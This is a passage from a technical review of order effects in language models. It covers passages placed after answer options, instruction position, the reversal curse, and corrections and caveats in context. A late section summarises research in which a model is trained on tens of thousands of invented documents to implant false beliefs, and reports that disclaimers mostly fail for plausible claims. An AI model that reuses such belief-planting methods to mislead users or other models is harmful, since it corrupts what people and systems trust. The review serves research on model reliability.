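Written reasoning also comes after the passage, and when Ok and Lee added "Let's think step by step", the gap shrank to 7.47 points. Accuracy with the passage last didn't rise, at 50.64%; the gap shrank because accuracy with the passage first fell further, to 58.11%. Ok and Lee warn against comparing these accuracies with the earlier ones, because here they took the answer from the model's written text instead of comparing the probabilities of the four letters. The smaller gap is therefore only modest evidence that reasoning helped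 these small models use a late passage.

The evidence from Gemini is much clearer. Ok and Lee tested Gemini 3 Flash with its built-in reasoning switched off, and it scored 87.35% with the passage first and 75.50% with the passage last. When they asked it to reason in writing, the scores rose to 92.90% and 90.93%, which reduced the gap from 11.84 points to 1.97. Leading models now usually reason before answering difficult questions, so the smaller gap is probably a better guide to their behavior.

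### What the mask does and doesn't rule out

Ok and Lee state their explanation formally. Let $C$ be the context (here the passage), $Q$ the question, $O$ the options and $h_O$ the hidden states of the options. With the passage last, the model computes these states from the question and the options alone, so

$$h_O=f(Q,O)\quad\text{and therefore}\quad I(h_O;C\mid Q,O)=0$$

The second expression is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much information $h_O$ contains about the passage beyond what the question and options already provide. The condition is needed because a list of vehicles, for example, already suggests that the passage is about transport. When the passage comes after the options, the option states can contain that hint but no further information about the passage. When the passage comes first, $h_O=f(C,Q,O)$, and this limit doesn't apply.

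This result follows from the mask alone, but it concerns only the states of the options, and the model can use other states to answer. The last token of the prompt can attend to both the options and the passage, and Ok and Lee acknowledge that an ideal model could do the whole comparison at that token. The mask creates a bottleneck, and the experiments show that these models handle it poorly.

The model can also compare the passage with the options before the final step, although Ok and Lee write that the comparison has to happen there. The passage comes after the options, so its tokens can attend to them. When the model reaches "took the bus", the state of "bus" can encode that this matches option B. The words "Among A to D, the answer is:" provide several more positions that can attend to everything before them.

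The usual order also loses information, because the model processes the passage without access to the question. Either order leaves one part of the prompt without information from another, and the mask alone doesn't determine which loss is worse. A person might well prefer to see the question first. The experiments show that these models depend more on having information from the passage when they process the options than on the reverse, but they don't show why.

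Some results suggest that models can use a passage that comes last. Ok and Lee describe such a passage as inaccessible because the 21 models did hardly better with it than with no passage. But Gemini scored 66.43% without the passage and 9 points more with it last. Ok and Lee also gave ten models questions from SQuAD 2.0, which have no options and are answered with a phrase from the passage. They scored the overlap between the model's words and the correct phrase from 0 to 100. The average was 61.2 with the passage before the question, 49.5 with the passage after it and 17.3 without it.

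The position of the right answer mattered too. Moving the passage to the end lowered scores by 22.4 points when the right answer was A, but by only 9.9 when it was D. Ok and Lee attribute this to D being nearest to the passage. The mask can't explain the difference, because all four options come before the passage and none can attend to it. A tendency to choose the last option when unsure could produce the same pattern.

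This leaves room for the training data to play a part. Ok and Lee consider that explanation ruled out, but their tests address only some versions of it. Base and instruction-tuned models show similar gaps, so instruction tuning isn't the main cause. Pretraining could still be, since passages may also come mostly before questions in that much larger body of data. Giving a model five examples of the unusual order in a prompt isn't equivalent to training on it either, and even five examples helped some models considerably, with Qwen3-0.6B gaining 11.1 points.

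Both explanations may well be true. When the passage comes after the options, the mask forces a model to compare the two at positions after the options, and a model that has rarely had to do this in training may not have learned to do it well. Dream shows that a model without a strict left-to-right order can avoid the gap, but it was also trained differently from the others. A cleaner test, which Ok and Lee didn't try, would train the same causal model on both orders equally often and measure how much of the gap remained.

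### The order of examples and premises

Researchers had already noticed that order matters, mostly in prompts that contain several solved examples for the model to imitate. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues in which the best order of the same examples beat others by up to 30%. The early remedy was to search for a good order. Xiang and colleagues looked for the cause and, like Ok and Lee later, compared causal models with models that read the prompt in both directions.

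One study tested each question with the same ten examples in 20 random orders and took the most frequent answer as the model's choice. For the questions where this choice was right, it measured how often at least one order led to a wrong answer. When the task was to rate the sentiment of a text on a five-point scale, this happened for 6.7% of those questions with the largest Flan-T5 and 58.4% with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. The difference was much smaller on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the rate was about 10% to 11% for models that read in both directions and 18% to 25% for causal ones.

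The causal mask may explain this, because it lets the model process each example using only the text before it. The same example therefore has different states in different positions. Xiang and colleagues moved one example through the prompt and compared the states of one of its words. The similarity usually stayed above 0.90 in a Flan-T5 model but fell as low as 0.55 in a Llama model. They then trained causal models to give early examples states closer to those the same examples would have in last place. This made the answers depend less on the order, even though the mask was still there. Training can therefore reduce at least some order effects in causal models, which is another reason not to rule it out as part of the explanation for Ok and Lee's results.

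The order of premises in a logic problem can matter for the same reason. Take the rule "If there is a strike, Ana takes the bus" and the fact "There is a strike." If the fact comes first, the model's hidden states at the rule can already encode that Ana takes the bus, but if the rule comes first, the model can't draw that conclusion until it reaches the fact. Long chains of premises in an awkward order require more of these late connections, which the model can make one at a time by writing out its reasoning.

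### Requests that come after a long text

Information at the end of a prompt isn't always at a disadvantage. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Position Matters in Sequence Generation with Large Language Models*, found that models translated and summarized better when the instruction came after the text. They trained LLaMA and BLOOMZ models of 1.7 to 13 billion parameters in two formats, with either "Translate the following sentences" before the text or "Translate the above sentences" after it. They tested each model in the format it had learned, so the results don't show what happens if a user rearranges a prompt for an existing model.

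The later instruction usually helped, though by very different amounts. BLEU measures translation quality from 0 to 100 by overlap with a human translation. From English to Chinese, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's score rose from 23.8 to 30.5, but the 13-billion-parameter version gained only half a point. On language pairs absent from this training, the larger model gained 1.1 points on average. It gained the most from German to French, 9.7 points, but lost 2.7 points on one pair. Two language professionals checked 1,000 translations from English to Chinese and found invented content or ignored instructions in 4.8% of the translations with the instruction first and 1.7% with it last.

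Liu and colleagues argue that models tend to attend to nearby words, so an instruction before a long text may have too little influence by the time the model starts to write. They also give a mathematical argument. For a text $x$, an instruction $i$ and a response $y$, they derive

$$P(y\mid x,i)\propto P(y)\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

for the instruction last and

$$P(y\mid i,x)\propto P(y)\,P(x\mid y,i)$$

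for the instruction first. On their reading, the first formula favours responses that fit the instruction and the second favours responses that cover the text. This is not convincing, because Bayes' rule allows either form for either order. The first formula also assumes that a text and its response are independent when there is no instruction, which is hardly true of a sentence and its translation. The measured improvements are better evidence than the derivation.

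Anthropic and Google give similar advice for long prompts. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, recommends putting documents of 20,000 tokens or more near the top, above the question, instructions and examples. Anthropic's 2025 guide said that putting the question at the end could improve responses by up to 30% in Anthropic's tests, but the current guide omits this figure. Google's *Long context* also recommends putting the question after all other material in most cases, especially when that material is long. Google's *Prompt design strategies* advises developers to try several orders.

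OpenAI's advice is more mixed. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* recommends putting instructions first, then examples, with context near the end because it may vary between requests. An OpenAI help page also recommends starting with the instructions. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* explains that, from GPT-6.2 onward, one of the company's programming interfaces adds the contents of its separate "instructions" field after the input. Developers can reuse the same instructions cheaply by putting them in a message at the start, where the cache can store them. OpenAI discusses the change in terms of caching and doesn't mention accuracy, so its recommendations are weak evidence about which order produces better answers.

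Late instructions can work even though late evidence fails. An instruction such as "Translate the above sentences" sets the next task. It can attend to the whole text, and it doesn't change the meaning of the words to be translated, so the states the model has already computed for them remain suitable. The same is true of a question after a document. But a passage that follows a list of options determines which option is right, and the model computed the states of all four options without it. In both cases, the order is better when the part that needs to draw on the other comes last.

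Ok and Lee's further tests support the advice to put questions last. On SQuAD, their ten models scored 11.7 points higher when the question followed the passage. The difference grew to 15.1 points when Ok and Lee added four irrelevant passages that shared words with the question. Distance may contribute, as Liu and colleagues would expect, since a question at the start is also far from the answer.

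A late message is harder for the model to handle when it changes the meaning of earlier text, and its grammatical form is a poor guide to whether it does. "Summarize the report above" and "In the report above, read 'profit' as 'loss' throughout" are both instructions, but only the second changes what earlier words mean, so any conclusions the model drew from those words may now be wrong. Correcting a meeting date poses the same difficulty as placing a passage after a list of options.

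## Is the reversal curse the same failure?

The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to answer from B to A. In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Researchers also trace this failure to left-to-right processing, and order matters as it does when a passage follows a list of options. But the reversal curse concerns facts learned in training, whereas late recontextualization concerns text in the model's context.

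### Invented celebrities and real parents

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on facts about celebrities who don't exist, so that the model couldn't have met them before. For 30 celebrities the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30 the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. A further 30 celebrities appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such statements can be turned around. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, then answered new questions as follows:

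| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Smaller GPT-3 models and a Llama model failed in the same way, and training on a larger set of 40,000 documents didn't help.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It could do so 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When asked to name each parent's child, GPT-4 succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4 had read each fact in each order. OpenAI may also have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. However,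 Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Recent models

All of these models are at least three years old. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Direct questions asked for the person or thing that came second in the article, and reverse questions asked for the one that came first. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse questions. Reasoning narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2, but it helped older models much less. *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (2024) reports that worked examples of the reverse reasoning hardly helped the four models it covers.

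A fact from Wikipedia has probably also appeared elsewhere in the training data in the reverse order, so the smaller gap doesn't show that newer models can reverse a fact they were trained on in only one order. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, controlled for this by training models on one order only. Qwen-3.5-4B then answered 81% to 100% of questions in the trained order and at most 3% in the reverse order. Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning models don't automatically avoid the curse, but they limited answers to 32 tokens, which left the model almost no room to reason.

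### Facts in the weights and facts in the context

A model stores what it learns in training in its weights, the numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Berglund and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 could reverse their invented facts when the facts were in the prompt instead. The prompt gave three solved examples, then a statement such as the one about Daphne Barrington, and asked who the director was. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, reversed 100% of the name-first statements and 96.67% of the others. The three larger models made no mistakes. GPT-3 had reversed practically none of the same facts when it had learned them in training.

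The causal mask doesn't get in the way here, because the question comes after both the name and the description.

Models must still learn this ability in training, and weak ones may lack it. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes an "in-context reversal curse" in GPT-2, which preferred a wrong completion when the prompt stated who was whose father and the next sentence reversed the relation. The larger Mistral-7B came much closer to overcoming the problem. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on facts about invented people, then tested them on prompts about new people, such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", where the correct completion is A. Accuracy was near 0% after training on 2,000 groups of people and 95% after 10,000. Even then, the models did worse when a question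 about the prompt reversed the order of the names. Zhu and colleagues caution that such prompts contain so few names that a model may succeed by simple matching.

### What the training loss rewards

Training tries to reduce a model's loss, which for a causal model is the sum of the surprisals of all the tokens in a text:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

When a model trains on "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time", the loss includes a term for predicting "Journey" after "Daphne Barrington directed A". Reducing that term makes the title more probable after the name. The loss also includes terms for the name, but the name comes before the title, so no term depends on how probable "Daphne Barrington" is after the title. The model can therefore minimize the loss without learning to name the director when given the title.

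A tiny model makes this concrete. Suppose that there are only four possible tokens and the training text is A followed by B. For every pair of tokens the model keeps a score $Y_{C,A}$, which says how strongly A predicts C, and it turns the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. Jeon and colleagues derive how the loss changes with each score:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial Y_{B,A}}=-(1-P(B\mid A)),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial Y_{C,A}}=P(C\mid A)\ \text{ for } C\neq B,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial Y_{C,B}}=0\ \text{ for all } C$$

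If every score starts at 0, each token has a 25% probability after either A or B. One training step of size 1 raises the score for B after A by 0.75 and lowers each of the other three scores after A by 0.25, so the probability of B after A rises to 48%. The scores after B don't change, so the probability of A after B stays at 25% even as more training moves the probability of B after A toward 100%.

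In a real model the two directions share weights, so training on one could affect the other. Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update might add information about B to the model's representation of A. Adding information about A to the representation of B would make sense too, but the update depends only on how well the model predicts B from A.

The loss therefore doesn't reward the reverse direction, but it doesn't rule it out. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 100 made-up couples. The training text included statements like "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", along with the trivial truths that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice and that the name of Bob is Bob. Alice never came after Bob in this text, yet the model could name Bob's wife about half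 the time, compared with almost never when it had learned only who the husbands were. The method is fragile, with accuracy falling from close to 100% for one-token names to 10% for three-token names. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2026) also reports a model design that breaks the curse without specially altered data or a change to the causal mask.

### Tests of the explanation

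If the training objective causes the curse, a different objective should remove it even when the facts and their order stay the same. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* with two GLM models, which can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks using the text on both sides. After training on Berglund and colleagues' name-first facts by filling in blanks, the models answered 88% and 74% of the reversed questions correctly. After next-token training on the same facts, both scored 0%, as did Llama. Other features of GLM can't explain the difference, because the same models failed with the ordinary objective.

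Lv and colleagues then adapted the method to Llama and called it BICO. During the extra training, they let each position attend in both directions and had the model predict hidden words. Llama had never attended to later words before, so they adjusted its position encoding to make the distances resemble those from its original training. They put the causal mask back for the test. Accuracy on reversed questions still rose by about 70 points, so the mask doesn't prevent a model from answering them.

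Changing the training data also works. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order. Names had to stay intact, because a model that has learned "Pfeiffer Lee Mary" may not be able to produce "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". On invented biographies, which always began with the person's name, accuracy at naming the person from all six biographical details rose from 0% to 99%. It stayed at about 0% when the question gave only the birth date. In the reversed biographies, the name came after all the other details, so the model learned to predict it from the details together and not from any one of them. The gains on real celebrities were small. Given the parent's name, a 1.4-billion-parameter model named the celebrity on the first attempt 3.6% of the time, up from 0.9%.

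Zhu and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that models don't understand inverse relations such as father and son. They included friendship, which is the same in both directions, and their models failed on reversed questions about friends much as they did on those about fathers and sons. When the training text gave people's jobs in both orders, the gap between forward and reversed questions almost disappeared.

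Whether the name or the description comes first in the training documents also affects whether a model can choose the right answer from a list. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six open models on the invented celebrities and gave them multiple-choice questions with four options. When the documents put the name first, the models chose correctly 65% to 78% of the time in both directions. When the documents put the description first, the models did about as well as chance, although they scored 85 to 94 out of 100 when asked for the name without options. When Lin and colleagues had models write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models usually began with a name. A model that starts from the names can check them against the description only if it has learned to get from names to descriptions.

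This gives a simpler explanation for a result from Calderon and colleagues. They found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, and concluded that models have learned the association in both directions but can't always recall it. But the options include the right answer, so a model can start from each option and recall the fact in the order it learned it, without having learned the reverse direction. Reasoning may help in the same way, by letting a model write down candidates and check them.

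### One fact or two

A model that no longer shows the reversal curse may have stored one fact that it can recall in either direction, or it may have stored each direction separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared three ways of training to find out which. The first was ordinary next-token prediction. The second was BERT's method, which hides words and has the model predict them from the text on both sides. The third, for causal models, showed the model each text twice, first with some words hidden and then complete. If the first copy hides "Daphne Barrington", the model has to predict her name in the second copy with the film title already in context, which supplies the term that the ordinary loss lacks.

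They used four sets of invented facts. Most facts appeared in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible, while the test facts appeared in one direction only. Next-token prediction scored close to 0% on reversed questions in every set. The other two methods did better, as the results for three of the sets show:

| Facts | Hidden words, text on both sides | Copy with hidden words, then full text |
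|---|---|---|
| 1,000 entities linked by 20 relations | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% |

For the nonsense words and the celebrities, the first column's results come from BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the second's from a Gemma model with 4 billion, so the two columns aren't a fair comparison of the methods.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the training, hiding other words but never the entity that a reversed question would ask for. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three sets with both methods. BERT has no causal mask, yet it showed the full reversal curse when training never required it to predict that entity, so attention in both directions is not enough to prevent the curse. On the first set, the method for causal models worked to some extent as long as training sometimes hid that entity, whereas the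 BERT method worked reliably only when training hid the entities at both ends of the fact.

To see what the successful models had stored, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal states from which the models produced their answers to a question and its reverse. The two states must differ somewhat, because one leads to the film and the other to the director, but if the model had stored a single fact, they should be closer to each other than to the states for unrelated facts. Across 20 facts, they were far apart. The researchers also looked for a consistent shift that turns a fact into its reverse. They subtracted one state from the other and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the result from the difference between the states for two separate facts. For the causal models, the classifier did no better than chance when the two facts were unrelated, and for BERT it mostly failed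 when the two facts were about the same entity.

This suggests that the models had learned two separate directions, although there may be a more complicated link between them that such a classifier can't detect. Jeon and colleagues' theory is compatible with this. In their one-layer model, hiding the name strengthens the association from title to name, and the model can use that association wherever the title appears in the sentence. The association from name to title is a separate entry. On one set of facts, LLaDA, a large model that learns by filling in hidden words, scored 92.3% on questions in the trained order and 81.5% on questions in reverse. Qwen-3.5-4B scored 100% and 0% on the same facts.

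### Why the curse is poor evidence about late instructions

The reversal curse and late recontextualization both involve left-to-right prediction. In training, a causal model practises predicting later words from earlier ones, but not the reverse. When it reads a prompt, its states for earlier words contain no information from later ones. Giving the model the same material in another order helps with both problems, through added training text for the reversal curse and a repeated passage for late recontextualization.

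But the two failures depend differently on the causal mask. The reversal curse can occur in BERT, which has no causal mask, and Llama lost most of it while keeping the mask. Training cannot make the state of "Thursday" reflect a later correction while the mask is in place.

The reversal curse also involves no conflict. "Daphne Barrington directed the film" remains true, but the model fails to retrieve it when the prompt starts with the film. After a correction, the model has two values in its context and has to use the newer one. The lingering influence that Ding measured came from the hidden states of words in the prompt, and a fact stored in the weights has no such states until it enters the context.

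A model that can't get from "A is B" to "B is A" therefore won't necessarily miss a late order to stop. The order is in the context, where GPT-3 reversed nearly every fact that it couldn't reverse from its weights. Berglund and colleagues did use instructions in one experiment. Llama-1 models trained on "Answer [question] with [answer]" gave the right answer more than 80% of the time, but those trained on "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]" did so less than 7% of the time. Because the models had seen these instructions only in training, and the prompt contained just the question, the result doesn't show what a model does with an instruction in its context.

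The reversal curse does matter when a developer corrects a model through training. An assistant trained on "The new head of finance is Ana" may fail to answer "What is Ana's job?", but will probably answer correctly if the same sentence is in its prompt. Studies that train models on documents labelling a claim false also test what a model learns through weight updates, so they too are only indirect evidence about corrections made during a conversation.

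## Does a corrected or qualified statement stop influencing the model?

People often keep using information after someone has retracted it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In the best-known experiment, by Johnson and Seifert (1994), participants read about a warehouse fire. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) used the same story, told in 15 short messages, in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*. The sixth message implies that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders caused the fire, and for some participants the thirteenth corrects this. Participants then answer questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?", and researchers count the answers that still blame the paint or the gas.

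Researchers compare this count with the counts for people who never saw the correction and people who never read about paint and gas. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, a correction typically lowers the count, but often not to the level of people who never saw the false information. The effect occurs even in people who remember the correction, and it extends to conclusions based on the false information. In an example from *The continued influence effect and situation models*, a news report blames a company for poisoning a town's water and later clears it, yet readers still tend to agree that the company should take responsibility. Giving people another explanation, such as arson, usually helps more than a correction alone, although Connor Desai and Reimers couldn't tell from their data on 78 online participants whether it did in their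 study.

A language model's context contains both the false statement and the correction word for word. If the false statement still influences the model, the reason can't simply be that the correction was lost.

### A corrected meeting date

Ding tested this with 200 items built from ten templates, including the one about the meeting on Thursday that is really on Monday. Other templates concerned cities, professions and musical instruments. After the correction came the words "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding compared the probabilities of the two days. In the control, the first statement was "The dinner is on Thursday", so the model had read "Thursday" just as often, but not about the meeting. The pull of the old value, $R$, is the difference between the two conditions:

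$$M=\log P(\text{Thursday})-\log P(\text{Monday}),\qquad R=M_{\text{corrected}}-M_{\text{control}}$$

In eight of nine models the pull was between 0.6 and 2.3 nats, so the corrected statement made the odds of the old value about 1.8 ($e^{0.6}$) to 10 ($e^{2.3}$) times as high as in the control. The pull wasn't reliably smaller in larger models. Among these eight, it was smallest in Qwen2.5-32B, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama had one of the largest, at 1.88 nats. In the ninth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the corrected statement lowered the log-odds of the old value by 2.2 nats. That is arguably the better response, because the correction rules out the old value, Thursday, for the meeting. The base version of this model had a pull of 1.35 nats, so instruction training may explain the difference. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also had such training, and its pull was 1.79 nats.

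A pull doesn't always produce a wrong answer. Suppose that in the control Monday is 100 times as probable as Thursday. A pull of 2.3 nats reduces this to 10 times, and the model will still almost always say Monday. But if Monday starts out only 5 times as probable, the same pull makes Thursday twice as probable as Monday. Ding reports $R$ but not $M$, so the results don't show how often the right value remains more probable. The measure therefore doesn't support Ding's conclusion that eight of nine models "still prefer" the corrected value. The right value probably does remain more probable in most simple cases. In Park and colleagues' similarly simple task with candidates and priorities, models usually switched to the right candidate when a withdrawal required it.

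Ding's test also differs from ordinary use. Seven of the nine models were base models, and none could reason before answering. Each item had only one correction, whereas the same value may change many times in a long conversation.

### Two routes for the old value

"Thursday" can influence the answer directly, if the last position attends to the old statement, or indirectly, if the words of the correction pick up information about Thursday and pass it on. To tell these apart, Ding blocked attention between selected parts of the text. Blocking the answer's attention to the correction increased the pull toward Thursday in all nine models, so the correction had been partly counteracting it.

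In five of the eight models that showed a pull toward the old statement, that statement seems to affect the answer mostly indirectly, through the words that come after it. Blocking the answer's attention to the old statement left 110% to 208% of the pull, while blocking attention to it from every later position left at most 21%. This makes sense because processing "Correction: the meeting is on Monday" may involve relating it to the earlier date, so the correction itself helps carry the old date forward.

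The direct route seems to matter more in the other three models: the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen2.5. In all three, the pull fell by at least half when the answer couldn't attend to the old statement. Hiding the old statement from all later positions should remove the pull by either route. Only the Llama model gave the expected result in both tests. The Qwen models fit this account poorly, because 113% of the pull remained in the smaller one and 290% of a small pull remained in the larger one.

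Ding also tested whether the old statement kept its pull because its hidden states were unchanged, as was largely the case for "the deer" in the garden-path sentences. Ding replaced those states with ones computed from the same words after the label "Mistake:". Unlike the originals, the replacements could reflect that the statement was wrong. Ding had expected the pull to shrink, but 72% to 108% of it remained in the eight models. The causal mask may therefore explain less about corrected statements than about garden-path sentences. It's also possible that a single word in front did little to change the states.

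### Early and late corrections in reasoning

A correction may come too late to help if the model has already built on the error. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*. They added plausible but wrong equations to 400 mathematics questions, as a student might when asking for help, and counted only questions that a model had previously answered correctly without the equations. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on these fell from 98.0% to 85.6%, and telling the model to correct any false information raised accuracy only to 88.2%.

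They then edited the reasoning of three Llama 3.2 models to include the right equation at a chosen point. The last column of the table shows the effect of a correction in the first step, calculated from the relative gains they report.

| Model size | No wrong equations | Wrong equations | Wrong equations, corrected in the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 71.7% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| 3 billion | 88.3% | 38.4% | 70.7% |
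| 11 billion | 88.4% | 38.3% | 77.2% |

Corrections helped most when they came in the first tenth of the reasoning, and less the later they came. In the smallest model, a correction after that point could leave accuracy lower than with no correction. Feng and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate in the early steps and become hard to undo. But a late correction also leaves fewer steps to redo the calculation, and their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

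Even the earliest correction came after the wrong equations in the prompt, yet it recovered most of the lost accuracy in the two larger models. A correction's effect seems to depend on whether it comes before the model has drawn conclusions from the error. When Feng and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples that put the correction in the first step, its accuracy on prompts with wrong equations rose to over 95%. All these models date from 2024, and newer reasoning models may be better at rechecking their own steps.

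### Misleading and correcting a model

A later correction may not fully undo the effect of an error if models are easier to mislead than to correct. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. After its first answer, each model saw the answers of six invented colleagues and could change its own. Models gave up a right answer 15.6% of the time when the colleagues disagreed with each other, and 62.9% of the time when all six gave the same wrong answer. When models had started with a wrong answer, seeing six right answers raised the rate of successful corrections only from 32.7% to 51.5%.

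Qu et al. acknowledge that these figures come from different questions. A question that a model first gets wrong is probably harder for it, so its answer may also be harder to correct. The colleagues in their study also gave no reasons for their answers.

The comparison has another weakness, because the disagreeing colleagues favored the right answer. Three of them gave it, while the other three each gave a different wrong answer. Full agreement therefore took the right answer from three votes to six, but took a wrong one from at most one vote to six. Qwen2.5-7B adopted the colleagues' answer almost every time they agreed, dropping 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones, so it was about as easy to correct as to mislead. But it had already corrected over half of its wrong answers when the colleagues disagreed, so the increase in corrections looks much smaller than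 the increase in dropped right answers. The other three models did give up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, though harder questions could explain that.

Park and colleagues found a different imbalance, in which a late message withdrawing evidence can lead models to replace answers that are still right with wrong ones. This wasn't limited to tasks where models choose between candidates. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, models answered correctly 81.3% of the time when the withdrawn evidence changed the right answer, but only 30.9% of the time when it didn't. Asking models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy when the right answer hadn't changed by an average of just 3.2 points across four tasks.

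### Caveats and disclaimers in a prompt

The causal mask suggests that labeling a statement as false should work better before the statement than after it, because only an earlier label can affect the model's internal states for the statement. Controlled comparisons of the same label in both positions are hard to find.

A column in Ding's appendix appears to compare a correction after the old statement with the label "Mistake:" before it, although the paper doesn't explain the column. If that reading is right, the old value was more probable with the later correction in six of nine models, by 0.14 to 2.04 nats. It was less probable in two and about the same in one. This is slight evidence that an early warning works better, but the two conditions also use different words.

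Models can usually handle a negation inside the statement itself. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tests models on moral dilemmas about whom to save. Some prompts mentioned a survey in which people preferred saving one group over another, and others said that people did not prefer this. The negation generally worked as intended, especially when models reasoned before answering, but some cases were contradictory. These prompts don't test a late caveat, because "not" comes before the preference it negates.

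A caveat also leaves the false claim in the text for others to repeat. In *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026), four models wrote short articles over several rounds from a mixture of true and false accounts. In one version, the models' articles became part of the material for the next round. By the fifth round, this had raised the share of articles containing the complete false claim by 7.3 percentage points, while the share endorsing it fell by 8.3 points. A model might attribute the claim to others and still pass every detail to the next writer.

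But when Liu removed the false details from the returned articles, later articles repeated the error about as often as before. The rest of the material still contained three false accounts for every true one. The experiment shows that a claim can keep appearing while endorsement of it declines, but it does not show that claims with caveats cause many later errors.

### Claims marked as false in training

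Developers can also put a disclaimer on a training document. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 invented documents about a false claim, mixed with ordinary web text. Some claims were plausible, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. In one test, every document began with a notice that it had been "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false".

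The notice weakened the model's belief (answers that agree with the claim) in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. When asked directly, the model could recognise a document with the notice as false, so it understood the notice but still learned the claim. Slocum and colleagues also tried more forceful wording, attributing the document to "Makebelievistan" in one version and listing exactly which parts were false in another, but this didn't help with plausible claims.

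One kind of label did work. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that the false facts were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer stated the claims as true. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents. They suggest that the model learned the claims as part of a role and kept them separate from its answers outside that role. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by examining the model's internals.

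All of these labels came before the false claim, so the causal mask can't explain why most of them failed. A label after the claim might do even less. If the claim consists of tokens $c_1, c_2$ and so on, and the label after it of tokens $d_1, d_2$ and so on, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t\log P(c_t\mid c_{<t})-\sum_t\log P(d_t\mid c,d_{<t})$$

The first sum is the same as for a document with no label, so training rewards the model just as much for predicting the claim. The second sum trains it to predict a label such as "the above is false" after the claim. This could help when a user asks whether the claim is true, but the loss doesn't require the model to stop using the claim elsewhere. When the label comes first, the model could in principle learn to produce the claim only after such a label. Slocum and colleagues didn't test labels at the end.

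A model that has learned a false claim responds better to some corrections than to others. Telling Slocum and colleagues' model that its training had included something false, and asking it to reason from first principles, only slightly weakened its belief. Pointing out contradictions didn't make it abandon the claim. A detailed account of the truth, presented as a web search result, worked much better, much as people usually rely less on a false explanation of a fire when they are given another one. But a detailed false account also swayed the original model, so this may show only that models give a lot of weight to search results.

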